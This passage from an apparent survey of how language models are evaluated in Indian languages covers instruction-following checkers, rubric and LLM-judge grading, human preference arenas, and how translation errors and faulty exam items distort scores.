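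Jayakumar and colleagues warn against comparing scores between the subsets because the prompts differ in topic, structure and complexity. These differences explain why the scores differ, but not why the order of the models changes so much. Across the 19 models with scores on both subsets, the rank correlation is about 0.76, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Among the ten that did best on the translated subset, it is only about 0.21. Roughly the same models are therefore weak on both subsets, but the order of the strong models on one subset has little relation to their order on the other.

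The mix of constraints probably explains much of the rise among small models. No prompt in the grounded subset requires JSON or a reply in English. Each prompt also appears to have only one constraint, because *Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning* (Raj, Maan and colleagues, 2026) reports identical prompt-level and instruction-level scores on this subset. On the translated subset, one of the paper's models scored 49.9% by prompt and 61.7% by instruction. Reducing the number of constraints per prompt helps a weak model more than a strong one, because the weak model was more likely to fail at least one of several constraints.

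A model can also easily pass some grounded prompts without doing the task. One Gujarati prompt supplies a repetitive one-paragraph news item and asks for a clearer version, also in one paragraph. A model that copied the item unchanged would meet the constraint. Requests to include a word have a similar weakness, since a model that repeats the prompt will use the word.

Raj and colleagues provide a rough measure of how often a model can pass with replies in the wrong script. In one of their several runs of a model from the Indian company Gnani.AI, only 5.4% of its output on the grounded subset was in the right script, yet it passed 28.7% of the prompts. If the 5.4% refers to whole replies, the checker accepted a reply in the wrong script on at least 23% of the prompts.

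Some small models do poorly. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small model trained from scratch for Tamil, which scored 18.8% on the grounded subset and 12.1% on the translated one. It sometimes produced a request for more details instead of the text. Llama-3.2-1B scored 55.1% on the Tamil grounded prompts, but under loose scoring, which is more forgiving.

Gemini 3 Pro should pass easy prompts, so they can't explain why it did so much worse on the grounded subset. Some prompts may be harder for a model that writes well. One Assamese prompt sent to the annotators asks for a short report on a hunger strike against the Citizenship (Amendment) Act, with the word for "citizenship" exactly four times. The Act's name contains that word, so a detailed report could easily use it more than four times. A Kannada prompt is harder still, because it asks for a dialogue in which an official stresses that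 nobody may use the word "building", but the reply must not contain that word.

The scores also cluster by developer. Google's models, from Gemma-3-4B up to Gemini 3 Pro, score between 60.2% and 63.3% on the grounded subset, although they are 30 points apart on the translated one. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini both score about 76%. Models from one developer tend to write in similar ways, such as giving long replies or adding headings, which could affect counts of words, sentences or paragraphs. These similarities would explain the clusters better than a sudden loss of ability in the strongest Google models.

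Results can also conflict because of the language a model replies in. Raj and colleagues compared the Gnani.AI model before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The rewards didn't depend on the language of the reply. Strict scores rose from 37.5% to 49.9% on the translated subset but fell from 40.5% to 33.1% on the grounded one. On a separate reading test in Indian languages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. An English reply can still have the right number of bullet points, but it won't normally contain a required Odia word.

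Gemini 3 Pro probably doesn't have this problem. Two-fifths of the translated prompts also have keywords, and a model that kept replying in English could hardly have scored 90% on them.

Faulty checkers are another likely cause. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* reports errors in the released checking code, with more affected items in the grounded subset. Checks that never enforce their constraint help weak models most, and checks that reject correct replies hurt strong models most, so together they would push all scores towards the middle. Scores on the grounded subset fit this pattern, ranging from 41% to 76%. To put Gemini 3 Pro below Llama-3.1-8B, though, the errors would also have to affect some models' writing styles more than others'.

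The most plausible explanation is that easier prompts raised the small models' scores, while Google's models lost points for their stylistic habits, and perhaps because the checkers handled those habits badly. Breaking down the grounded subset's results by type of constraint could test this. For now, the translated subset is better for comparing strong models, because its ranking is much closer to the English one.

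Different organisations' results on the grounded subset are also hard to compare. The Gnani.AI model scored 28.7%, 33.1% and 63.9% in three runs with different test settings, and Raj and colleagues did not find the reason. The right script made up 54.2% of its output in the best run and 5.4% in the worst, so the language of the replies may explain much of the difference.

### What a reply can get wrong and still pass

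The program checks only the constraints, so a reply to the ice-rink question could name the wrong builder and still pass. The prime minister's advice on a rupee must be at least 600 words in Bengali, but it doesn't have to be useful or sound like a prime minister. A model could reach the minimum by repeating itself.

A model's score can improve even as it uses the right script less often. Raj and colleagues trained another version of the Gnani.AI model with rewards for meeting constraints in Indian languages and for using the right script. Its score on the translated subset rose from 37.5% before reinforcement learning to 63.3% after. But the share of its output in the right script fell from 95.1% to 84.6%.

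This version scored 60.0% on the grounded subset, and *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* gives 48.9% for the best other open model in its comparison. Constraints that a program can check are easy to turn into training rewards, so a high score may partly reflect practice on the same kinds of constraint. This version scored 13 points lower on a programming test and 14 points lower on MMLU-Pro than the version trained without these rewards. Several parts of the training had changed at once, so the new rewards may not have caused those losses.

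The model that follows constraints better isn't always more useful. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* tested models on a repaired version of IndicIFEval and on IndiVibe, Sarvam AI's set of open-ended requests, with a Gemini model as the judge. Qwen3-30B met all the constraints in 66.7% of prompts and scored 31.4 for usefulness. Sarvam-30B met them in only 45.5% but scored 63.1, so the choice between them for a Hindi chatbot would depend on the test. Sarvam's test may favor its own models. Among the strongest models the two scores were closer, with Gemma-4-31B at 85.0% and 77.6, so following constraints and being useful often go together.

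## Answering freely: grading by models and by people

A simple program can count the paragraphs in an answer about crop insurance, but it can't judge whether the answer would help a farmer. Many different answers could help, so an answer key can't list them all. A person or an LLM judge (a language model that grades other models' answers) has to read the answers and judge their quality. The grader can score an answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a good answer to that question must meet, or pick the better of two answers.

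### How IndQA grades an answer

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a benchmark of 2,278 questions about Indian culture and everyday life. It covers ten Indian languages, English and Hinglish, and subjects from law and literature to food and sport. The 261 experts who wrote and reviewed the questions include a chess grandmaster, a Malayalam poet and a professor who specialises in the temples of Odisha. OpenAI built IndQA because leading models all scored high on translated exams and most existing tests involved only translation or multiple choice.

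For each question, the experts also wrote an English translation, an ideal answer and a set of criteria, each worth a number of points. A model then decides whether an answer meets each criterion:

rubric score = points for the criteria met ÷ all the points available

Suppose a question asks in Malayalam why families in Kerala lay carpets of flowers at Onam. An expert might give 5 points for linking the carpets to Mahabali's return, 3 for explaining that families enlarge them over ten days, and 2 for naming a flower they use. An answer that meets the first and third criteria gets 7 points out of 10.

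The rubric turns one vague decision into several narrow ones, and the wording of the answer no longer matters. But the score depends on the expert's weights. If the first two criteria were worth 3 and 5 points instead, the same answer would get 50%. True and useful remarks that the expert didn't think of get no points. If all the criteria are about facts, an answer in clumsy Malayalam can get full marks. OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for how often the grading model agrees with the experts.

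*Inspect India Evals* (2026) uses the same approach for 300 questions about the constitution, history, health policy, agriculture and state government, with four criteria per question. Sarvam-M, a 24-billion-parameter Indian model, scored highest, at 60.0%. The paper attributes this partly to the model's knowledge of regional traditions and festivals, which is doubtful because festivals aren't among the five subjects.

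### Questions chosen because models failed them

To make IndQA hard, OpenAI tested the experts' questions on its strongest models at the time (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5) and kept only those that a majority of these models failed to answer acceptably. This leaves room for later models to improve, but a score of 35% doesn't measure how often a model fails on ordinary questions about India, because OpenAI removed the easier ones.

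The filter also makes comparisons between companies' models less fair. Suppose two equally good models each answer half of a large set of questions acceptably, and their failures are unrelated. If the testers keep only the questions the first model failed, that model will score close to zero, while the second will still score about 50%. The effect on IndQA is smaller because models tend to fail on many of the same questions, the filter used several models, and the rubrics give partial credit. Still, OpenAI acknowledges that the filter could put all its models at a disadvantage.

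At launch, GPT-5 scored 34.9%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 34.3%, xAI's Grok 4 28.5% and GPT-4o 20.3%, according to the Indian exam-preparation site Adda247. GPT-5 led Gemini by only 0.6 points, but it might have led by more on the unfiltered questions, because the filter directly disadvantaged GPT-5 and not Gemini. The filter probably also exaggerates the gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5, since OpenAI tested every question on GPT-4o but only some on GPT-5. Much of the improvement still seems real, because the older GPT-4 Turbo, which wasn't used in the filter, scored 12.1%.

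These models are more than a year old. OpenAI planned to share results for later ones, but none seem to be public. Its announcement doesn't mention a download of the full question set, so other researchers can't easily run the test or check the grader's work.

GPT-5 scored about 45% in Hindi and 44% in Hinglish, and its lowest scores were in Bengali and Telugu. The experts wrote different questions for each language, so these scores don't show that GPT-5 is worse at Bengali than at Hindi. The Bengali questions may cover more obscure subjects or have stricter rubrics. Each language also has only about 190 questions on average, so chance alone could move its score by several points. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across languages and intends to use IndQA to track the progress of one family of models over time.

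### Short facts and a small judge

*L3Cube-IndicQuest v2*, from August 2026, avoids most of the problems with rubrics by asking only for facts. Each of its 3,471 questions has one right answer of one to five words, such as the name of India's oldest football tournament (the Durand Cup). Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the questions from textbooks, exam-preparation books and reference works, then checked them in a second pass. Three people reviewed the questions that passed and removed 20–25% of them. GPT-5.4 Mini then translated the English questions into 19 Indian languages.

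Unlike IndQA, this benchmark is public and has the same questions in every language, which makes comparisons between languages fairer. But none of the questions were originally written in an Indian language, and answering them means recalling a name, which is a much smaller task than explaining a custom.

The judge is Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model. It receives the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer, and decides whether the two answers match. For example, it can accept "Shivaji Raje Bhosle" where the reference answer is "Chhatrapati Shivaji Maharaj". The team also scored the English answers with a program that searched them for the exact reference answer.

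| Model | Gemma 3 12B as judge (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.9 | 62.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 62.2 | 37.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 60.1 | 37.8 |
| Sarvam 30B | 48.7 | 27.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.1 | 21.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.4 | 18.2 |

The two methods give almost the same ranking, but the judge's scores are 17 to 25 points higher. Much of this difference probably comes from correct answers that only the judge accepts. For example, one answer is the name of a weapon, *waghnakh*, which is also spelled *vagh nakh*, and a program that looks for one spelling will reject the other. The difference is smallest in law and sport, where many answers are dates or English names. But the comparison can't show how often the judge accepts a wrong answer, and the team acknowledges that the judge's decisions still need to be compared with people's.

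This matters more for the Indian languages, where the team used only the judge, and where a small model is more likely to misread an answer. The team tested Gemma 4 31B and Sarvam 30B in nine of these languages. Gemma scored higher in all nine, with 66.9% to Sarvam's 38.6% in Hindi.

However, some of the Gemma figures look wrong. Its reported score on 233 art questions in Assamese is 69.3%, but 161 right answers would be 69.1% and 162 would be 69.5%. Its Assamese score is also 0.7 to 0.9 points above its Telugu score in all nine subjects, although chance alone should make the gap vary more than that. The Odia, Sanskrit, Bengali and Tamil figures have similar problems. The overall conclusion probably still holds, because Gemma leads by at least 17 points in each of Hindi, Gujarati and Marathi, whose figures don't have these problems.

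Gemini ranked first, but it also wrote the questions, so they may be easier for it than for other models. This is unlikely to explain its entire lead of nearly 25 points.

### A rubric written for another country

A rubric can also set the wrong standard. Dey, S and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rubric*, tested a chatbot that answers questions about sexual and reproductive health for an underserved community in India. They found 637 relevant queries in HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, and used the 330 that were single-turn conversations. HealthBench's rubric-based automatic grader gave the chatbot consistently low scores, but trained annotators and public health experts found that many of the answers were medically accurate and suited to Indian culture.

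HealthBench often reflected Western conditions. Dey and colleagues give examples involving the law on breastfeeding in public, which fish are safe to eat during pregnancy, and how insurance covers the cost of care. An answer that is right for a woman in Mumbai can fail a criterion written for an American patient.

A better judge wouldn't solve this problem, because it would only apply the unsuitable criteria more faithfully. IndQA's use of Indian experts is more promising, although an expert in Delhi may also misjudge what a village in Odisha needs. The health study was preliminary, and the chatbot may have deserved some of its low scores, but the study does show that a low score should be checked when the rubric comes from another country.

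### Measuring agreement between judges and people

The usual way to check an LLM judge is to have people grade some of the same answers. The share of answers on which they agree can mislead, because two graders will sometimes agree by chance. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and a person each call half the answers good. If they did so at random, they would agree on 50% of them. If they agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Several versions exist for different numbers of graders, all following this pattern.

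LLM judges became popular after a 2023 study found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time when grading chatbots in English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews how researchers have since used them in other languages. It covers 33 papers and finds that researchers relied on a single judge in most of them and trusted it too readily in many. It cites papers by Hada and colleagues (2024) that found low reliability, and one by Fu and Liu (2025) that found judges particularly inconsistent in low-resource languages. LLM judges are most tempting in these languages because qualified human graders are hard to find.

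The review lists three well-known biases of LLM judges: they can favour the answer shown first, the longer answer, or their own answer. Because of the last bias, Dussolle and colleagues avoided LLM judges in M-IFEval and used only verifiable instructions.

### What Pariksha found

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared an LLM judge with human judges on a large scale in ten Indian languages. Native speakers wrote 20 questions for each language, half about health and finance and half about local culture. One Kannada question asks why film actors don't become prominent in Karnataka's politics as they do in neighbouring states. The study tested 30 models, with 12 to 20 in each language.

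Three native speakers then graded each item on their phones. They worked for Karya, a data company that recruits in every Indian state, with a focus on rural and marginalised communities. In 21,690 cases, they saw two answers and picked the better one or declared a tie. They also gave 8,640 scores to single answers for task quality, language and freedom from invented facts. With three graders per item, this produced 90,990 human judgements. GPT-4 also did both tasks with similar instructions. The table shows the average kappa.

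| Task and questions | People with each other | People with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the better answer, all | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| – cultural | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| – health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Scoring single answers, all | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| – cultural | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| – health and finance | 0.49 | 0.37 |

GPT-4 was nearly as good as another person at picking the better of two answers about health or finance. It was much worse at scoring single answers, especially about culture. The table may slightly overstate how well GPT-4 did, because it compares GPT-4 with the combined view of three people, which is steadier than one person's view.

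Watts and colleagues examined why GPT-4 and people disagreed, and found that GPT-4 was too generous. It often missed invented facts and grammar mistakes. When people thought both answers in a pair contained invented facts, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people. GPT-4 also favoured its own answers. It ranked itself 1.4 places higher on average than people ranked it, the largest rise among the 11 models compared.

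But many small errors cancel out when the aim is to rank models. Watts and colleagues compared GPT-4's ranking with people's using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are the same and −1 when one reverses the other. The average tau was 0.76 when answers were judged in pairs, so GPT-4 and the people put about 88% of pairs of models in the same order. When answers were scored singly, it was 0.65, or about 83%. In Marathi, GPT-4 had low agreement with people on individual pairs of answers, yet tau was 0.82. In Bengali, tau fell to 0.43 for single answers, so about 28% of the model pairs were in a different order.

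These results come from GPT-4, now an old model, and only 20 questions per language. A current judge would probably detect more grammatical mistakes. It's less clear that it would be accurate about what people in Karnataka think of film actors.

Researchers keep using model judges despite such results because of the cost of human grading. Karya paid workers 10 rupees for each item, which took about five minutes. At five minutes each, the human judgements in Pariksha took roughly 7,600 hours.

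### Narrow labels and newer judges

Later studies report higher agreement, but mostly on easier decisions. For *IndicSafe* (2026), 18 bilingual annotators checked about 3,000 answers that GPT-4o had labelled as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal, and the average kappa was 0.64. In *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026), GPT-5.1 sorted parts of medical conversations into categories. Its agreement with the average of two human annotators was 0.85 in English, 0.81 in Hindi and 0.80 in Telugu, while the kappas between the two annotators were around 0.7. GPT-5.1 may therefore be about as reliable as a person at this task, although the sample was only ten conversations per language.

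Khullar and colleagues used a judge to decide whether a model had understood romanised health messages. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 95% of the Hindi messages but only 75% of the Nepali ones. Each language had only 20 messages, so the difference is four messages.

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) used Gemma-4-31B to judge whether models had refused a request. Native speakers of five Indian languages each checked 320 of its decisions and almost always agreed, except in Telugu, where the reviewer disagreed with 68. Four of the 16 Telugu prompts accounted for 46 of these disagreements, so the reviewer may have had a different idea of what counts as a refusal, and the judge may have no general problem with Telugu. The reviewers saw the judge's label before deciding, which could have made them more likely to agree.

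Refusals are usually obvious from the text, but the quality of a model's advice about a home loan is much harder to assess, so high agreement on refusals doesn't mean that the judge can be trusted to grade the advice.

Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, in *Samiksha*, studied this harder kind of decision with newer model judges. They consulted 14 civil society organisations about what people ask chatbots. Native speakers then wrote 23,785 questions about health, law, education and finance in ten Indian languages and Indian English. People made about 150,000 judgements of the answers, which four open models, including Gemma-3-27B and Sarvam-M, also graded. The models' judgements differed significantly from the people's. Adjusting the judges to match human preferences made them more reliable, but limitations remained.

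### How votes become a ranking

In a pairwise test, each vote shows only which of two answers a reader preferred. The Bradley–Terry model turns many such votes into a ranking by giving each language model a strength *s*, so that:

probability that A beats B = *s*(A) ÷ (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 75 of 100 against C. If C's strength is 1, B's is 3, because 3 ÷ (3 + 1) is 75%. A's is 4.5, because 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 3) is 60%. The formula predicts that A would beat C about 82% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. With many models, the votes rarely fit the formula exactly, so a program finds the strengths that make the actual votes most likely.

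Leaderboards often convert these strengths to Elo ratings, a scale from chess. The difference between two models' ratings is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their strengths. In the example, A would be 70 points above B and 261 above C.

The ratings are relative, so the top model may still be poor. In Samiksha, people could choose "both are good" or "both are bad" instead of a winner. They chose "both are good" in only 0.6% of comparisons and "both are bad" in 23.8%, rising to 39.3% in Tamil.

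Comparing answers in pairs can also rank models differently from scoring each answer alone. In Samiksha, GPT-5 came last of 14 models when people scored answers one at a time, but second when they compared answers in pairs. Bhat and colleagues describe GPT-5's answers as long, full of jargon and poorly adapted to Indian users. The scoring rules may explain part of the difference. For content and for language, an answer got 3 points if the reader found no flaw, 2 for one flaw and 1 for two or more. A long answer has more room for flaws, but a reader may still prefer it to a short one that leaves things out. The scores for single answers were also close, with only 0.25 points between the first and last models on a scale from 1 to 3.

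### Who votes

Pairwise tests of Indian languages differ mainly in who writes the requests and who judges the answers.

| Test | Who writes the requests | Who picks the better answer | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pariksha | Researchers and Karya workers | Karya workers, and GPT-4 separately | 10 |
| Samiksha | Karya workers | Karya workers, and four open models separately | 10 and Indian English |
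| Indic LLM-Arena | Visitors to the website | The same visitors | Any language or mixture |
| IndiVibe | Sarvam AI, in English | Gemini 3 | 22, each in two scripts |

AI4Bharat launched Indic LLM-Arena in November 2025 with support from Google Cloud. A visitor types or speaks a request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie (Khan, 2025, *Indic LLM-Arena*). The visitor can mix languages, for example by using the English words "review" and "meals" in a Hindi question about a restaurant. The site then ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry method.

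The site launched without a leaderboard. Khan promised to add one when there were enough votes, along with separate rankings by language and subject, and to release all the anonymised data. The choice of models was also narrow. Sankrityayan (2025), in *We Judged AI Models for Indian Experiences with the all-new Indic LLM-Arena*, counted ten OpenAI models, five from Google, three from Meta and one from Alibaba. Anthropic's Claude models were missing, and so was Sarvam-1, although comparing Indian models with foreign ones would be an obvious use for the site.

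In IndiVibe, the pairwise benchmark that Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes, Google's Gemini 3 compares the answers for fluency, use of the right language and script, usefulness and length. Sarvam AI supplies a reference answer in English from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to help Gemini judge usefulness. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* lists IndiVibe as a human-preference test, but no people vote in it.

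The benchmark has 110 English requests, of which 50 are general chat and 60 are about science, mathematics and programming. Sarvam AI translated each one into all 22 scheduled languages, in both native script and Latin letters. Few other tests cover romanised text in so many languages. But the requests didn't come from people speaking these languages, and more than half are on subjects where Indian culture hardly matters.

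Sarvam AI published the requests and the judge's instructions, so others can repeat the test. It reports that Sarvam-105B won 90% of its comparisons on average and Sarvam-30B won 89%, but a win rate depends on the opponents. When NVIDIA and AI4Bharat ran IndiVibe with newer models, Gemma-4-31B scored well above Sarvam-30B for usefulness. No one has published a comparison of Gemini 3's decisions with native speakers' in languages such as Santali or Bodo, where an LLM judge is probably least reliable.

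### What a preference measures

Preference votes need no answer key or rubric, so they can cover any request people make. They also capture qualities that are hard to put into criteria. Watts and colleagues found that people liked answers that were friendly and well laid out, used everyday language and gave examples, all of which help someone trying to understand a bank loan. Most of the graders found it easier to compare two answers than to score one, which may be why they agreed with each other slightly more often when comparing. The questions in an open arena also keep changing, so developers can't train a model on them in advance as easily as on a fixed test.

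People may prefer an answer that is wrong. In the Pariksha pairs where people thought both answers contained invented facts, they still picked a winner more than half the time. Some graders had to search the web to check facts. In an earlier version of Samiksha, Bhat and colleagues asked people whether answers were factually correct. Non-experts found this hard to judge, so in the later version the researchers asked people how much they would trust the answer. Trust is useful to measure in a chatbot, but people can trust wrong answers, such as bad medical advice.

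Length may also influence votes. In Pariksha, GPT-4 picked the longer answer about 60% of the time when the two differed by 40 to 100 words, and people favoured longer answers slightly more than GPT-4 did. Longer answers may contain more useful information, so this preference isn't necessarily a bias. It weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words, perhaps because very long answers were more likely to contain gibberish. A developer could still gain votes by making a model's answers somewhat longer. In IndiVibe, the judge considers length separately, which is meant to prevent this.

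Results can also depend on who judges the answers. Karya's workers include many people from rural areas, but they are paid to grade questions that others chose. Visitors to Indic LLM-Arena ask their own questions, but they need internet access and enough interest in AI to find the site. They are probably younger, more urban and better at English than most Indians. A model that handles Hinglish well could therefore do better on the arena than it would among farmers who speak only Marathi.

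Speakers of the same language can want different answers. When asked in Bengali about paying an electricity bill online, one model in Samiksha recommended bKash and Nagad, which are payment services in Bangladesh. A reader in Dhaka would prefer that answer, but an Indian reader would prefer one about PhonePe. A leaderboard that pools their votes can't show which model is better for either group.

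## What translation and faulty items do to a test

Bengali speakers in Dhaka and Kolkata may want different answers to a question about paying a bill, and a question translated from American English may suit neither group. But many Indian-language tests consist of items translated from English. Others use native items, which people wrote in the language or collected from Indian sources. Both kinds contain faults that can change a model's score without any change in the model.

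### The case for each kind of test

A translated test is normally a parallel test, with the same items in every language. If a model solves a set of maths problems in English but fails many of them in Telugu, the cause is probably the language or the translation, because the maths hasn't changed. Translating a test also takes little work, since the answers and the scoring rule already exist. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, NVIDIA and AI4Bharat give both reasons for translating much of their test collection, and call translation a practical first step.

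The best argument for native tests is that a translated item still describes the place it came from. Translating an American exam won't produce a question about how much the PM-Kisan scheme pays farmers. The setting can matter even in maths. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat cite a study by Tomar and colleagues that changed the cultural setting of school maths problems but kept the sums the same. Models' scores differed consistently between the two versions.

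Native items usually differ between languages, which makes scores harder to compare. All ten models that NVIDIA and AI4Bharat tested did better on the English part of MILU-1.5 than on the Indian-language parts, but the English questions may be easier, since most of MILU's questions differ between languages. The paper nevertheless treats these scores as directly comparable.

A test can partly combine the two approaches, as L3Cube-IndicQuest v2 does with questions about India translated from English.

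### Three ways a translated item can fail

The most damaging fault is a translation that changes the right answer. *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning* (2024) found such items in the Hindi and Urdu versions of XNLI, a test in which a model must identify how two sentences are logically related. Human translators produced the sentences, but the answers came unchanged from the English version. In one pair, the first sentence implies that some people have already been captured. The second was translated in the wrong tense and implies that they didn't want to get caught. A model that called this pair a contradiction was marked wrong, although its answer fitted the translated text.

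Indian scripts can cause the same fault in science questions. In genetics, RR, Rr and rr are three different gene combinations. If a translator writes the letters in a script without capitals, the three answer options become identical.

A translation can also keep roughly the right meaning but use words that no speaker would choose. Another XNLI item includes the line "it's nice with me working at home because i can wear pants". Google's translation includes "mere saath ghar par kaam karna accha hai" (in Latin letters), which follows the English closely but sounds like "it's good to work at home together with me". The odd wording also shifts the meaning here, so this fault can be hard to separate from the first.

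Finally, an item written in perfect Hindi can still be about another country. One question in ChatRAG-Hi, from Kamath and colleagues, asks whether it is acceptable to take an infant into the Green Car of a Japanese bullet train. The passage given with the question contains the answer, so the model doesn't need to know Japanese etiquette. A foreign setting does more harm in a test without passages, such as a Marathi translation of MMLU.

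### How common translation faults are

For GSM8K-Hi, a Hindi version of a school maths test, Kamath and colleagues translated all 1,319 problems with Google's translation service. Annotators compared each translation with the English and flagged about 10% as inaccurate. Phrases such as "10 less than half the age of" are risky because a small translation error changes the calculation. If all the flagged problems had been unsolvable, a perfect model would have scored about 90% on the uncorrected test. After the team corrected the flagged translations, GPT-OSS-120B scored 96.3%.

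The rate may be higher for harder material. *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (Swastik R, 2026) used IndicTrans2 to translate 980 questions about diagrams and other images into six Indian languages. A program flagged about 24% of the items in each language for changes to numbers, notation or structure. Some flags were trivial, such as a formatting change to the option "Yes". But a check of 300 samples found a major error or omission in 19%, though the check relied partly on a language model and no native speaker has confirmed the figure.

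The eight models in the study scored 10 to 25 points lower in the Indian languages than in English. Swastik R treats these drops as an upper limit on the effect of language alone. The program flagged the same 194 items in all six languages, which suggests that the format of the English originals caused many of the problems.

Human translation isn't always better than machine translation, and text described as human-translated may have come from a machine. OpenAI says professional translators produced MMMLU, its multilingual version of MMLU. But *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models respond to false statements, reports that the Hindi items looked like old machine translations and contained ungrammatical constructions.

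The team showed its Hindi speakers three unlabelled versions of each of 50 items: OpenAI's Hindi, a new translation by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's Hindi after editing by Gemini. The new translation won 45% of the votes and the edited one 38%, leaving at most 17% for the original. Fifty items are too few to tell whether the new translation is better than the edited one, and the voters belonged to a team that already had doubts about the original. They also chose the version they preferred, so the result doesn't show how many of the original items had the wrong answer. Still, the label "human-translated" doesn't guarantee that a Hindi test is well written.

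### What happens to scores after correction

In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) measured how much such faults affect scores. They studied MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems professionally translated into ten languages, including Bengali and Telugu. When most strong models failed a translated problem, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate it again. They also clarified 22 of the English problems and rewrote the program that reads the final number from a model's reply. The table shows the percentage correct before and after these changes.

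| Model | English | Bengali | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6 → 99.6 | 90.4 → 98.8 | 92.8 → 99.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 99.6 | 94.4 → 99.2 | 92.4 → 99.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.4 → 100.0 | 45.2 → 91.2 | 85.6 → 93.6 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.4 → 97.6 | 85.6 → 93.2 | 78.8 → 90.0 |

Gemma often wrote its Bengali answers in Bengali numerals, which the old program couldn't match with the expected number. Its Bengali score doubled mainly because these numerals were then read correctly, which raised the score to 86.4% on the original questions. Gemma's gain in Telugu came entirely from the corrected questions.

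For the strongest models, the gap with English almost disappeared. The method makes this result somewhat likely, because the team kept retranslating or rewording failed problems until models could solve them. These changes could also have made a problem easier when it was hard only because the model read Telugu poorly. MGSM is close to saturation, so it can't reveal gaps on harder problems. The smaller models still did worse in Bengali and Telugu after the corrections.

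Models can score lower in a language than in English for reasons other than bad translation. *XLGoBench* (2026) generates algorithmic puzzles from templates that people have checked in each language, so translation errors are much less likely. Of its six languages other than English, Tamil and Telugu still had the largest gaps with English. The paper suggests that this is because models have seen relatively little text in those two languages.

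### Does localising a prompt raise the score?

Localisation means adapting a translated item to local names, facts and conventions. *Marco-Bench-MIF* (Zeng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) localises IFEval for 30 languages, including Bengali, Nepali and Urdu. For example, it changes a request for a story about a child celebrating Thanksgiving into one about Diwali. The Diwali version also asks for the story to include lighting lamps and sharing sweets, a requirement the original lacks. Localising a prompt can therefore change its difficulty as well as its setting.

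According to the paper's abstract, machine-translated prompts understate accuracy by 7–22% compared with localised ones. The comparison covers five languages, none of them Indian, and most of the detailed results show a much smaller difference. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which a model met every constraint, averaged over 25 models.

| Language | Localised | Machine-translated |
|---|---|---|
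| Arabic | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Chinese | 55.2 | 53.6 |
| Malay | 56.3 | 57.4 |
| Spanish | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| Yoruba | 22.1 | 19.8 |

In Spanish and Malay, models did slightly better on the machine-translated prompts than on the localised ones. Some gaps were larger. In Yoruba, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7.1 points higher on the localised prompts, but GPT-4o scored 5.1 points lower. The gap can also depend on the measure. For Ministral-8B in Spanish, localisation raised the share of individual constraints met by 17 points, but the share of prompts with every constraint met by less than three.

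The 7–22% range is therefore a poor guide to how much an Indian-language score would change. Localisation is still worthwhile for testing requests that people in India might make, even if it doesn't raise scores.

### Exam questions that nobody can answer

Items originally written in the language being tested avoid translation faults but have others. *Test Set Quality in Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Chalamalasetti, Bernier-Colborne and colleagues, 2025) examined the Telugu and French parts of INCLUDE, whose questions come from local exams. Two native speakers of each language read every item, and the team kept only the items that neither reader had concerns about. They then did the same for 500 of MILU's Telugu questions and tested ten models before and after the cleaning.

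| Test | Questions before | Questions kept | GPT-4o (%) | Llama-3.3-70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCLUDE, Telugu | 548 | 285 | 63.1 → 66.3 | 49.8 → 59.3 |
| INCLUDE, French | 419 | 327 | 79.2 → 88.4 | 72.1 → 77.1 |
| MILU, Telugu | 500 | 383 | 70.0 → 74.4 | 61.8 → 64.2 |

Some questions were sound when an examiner wrote them but went out of date. One Telugu item in INCLUDE asks who won the "recent" Asian under-14 tennis championship, and the official answer seems to date from 2018. A MILU question asks for the current president of Cuba, and none of its options was right in 2025. A correct answer can also become debatable, as in a question about where the Chipko movement, a campaign to protect forests, began. It began in a part of Uttar Pradesh that is now in Uttarakhand, and both states are among the options. Another MILU question is faulty because it refers to a pie chart that is missing.

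The cleaning was strict, and most of the problem items in INCLUDE's Telugu part were in English. Such items don't test Telugu, but a model can still answer them. The published scores imply that GPT-4o got about 60% of the removed Telugu items right, so many of them must have been answerable.

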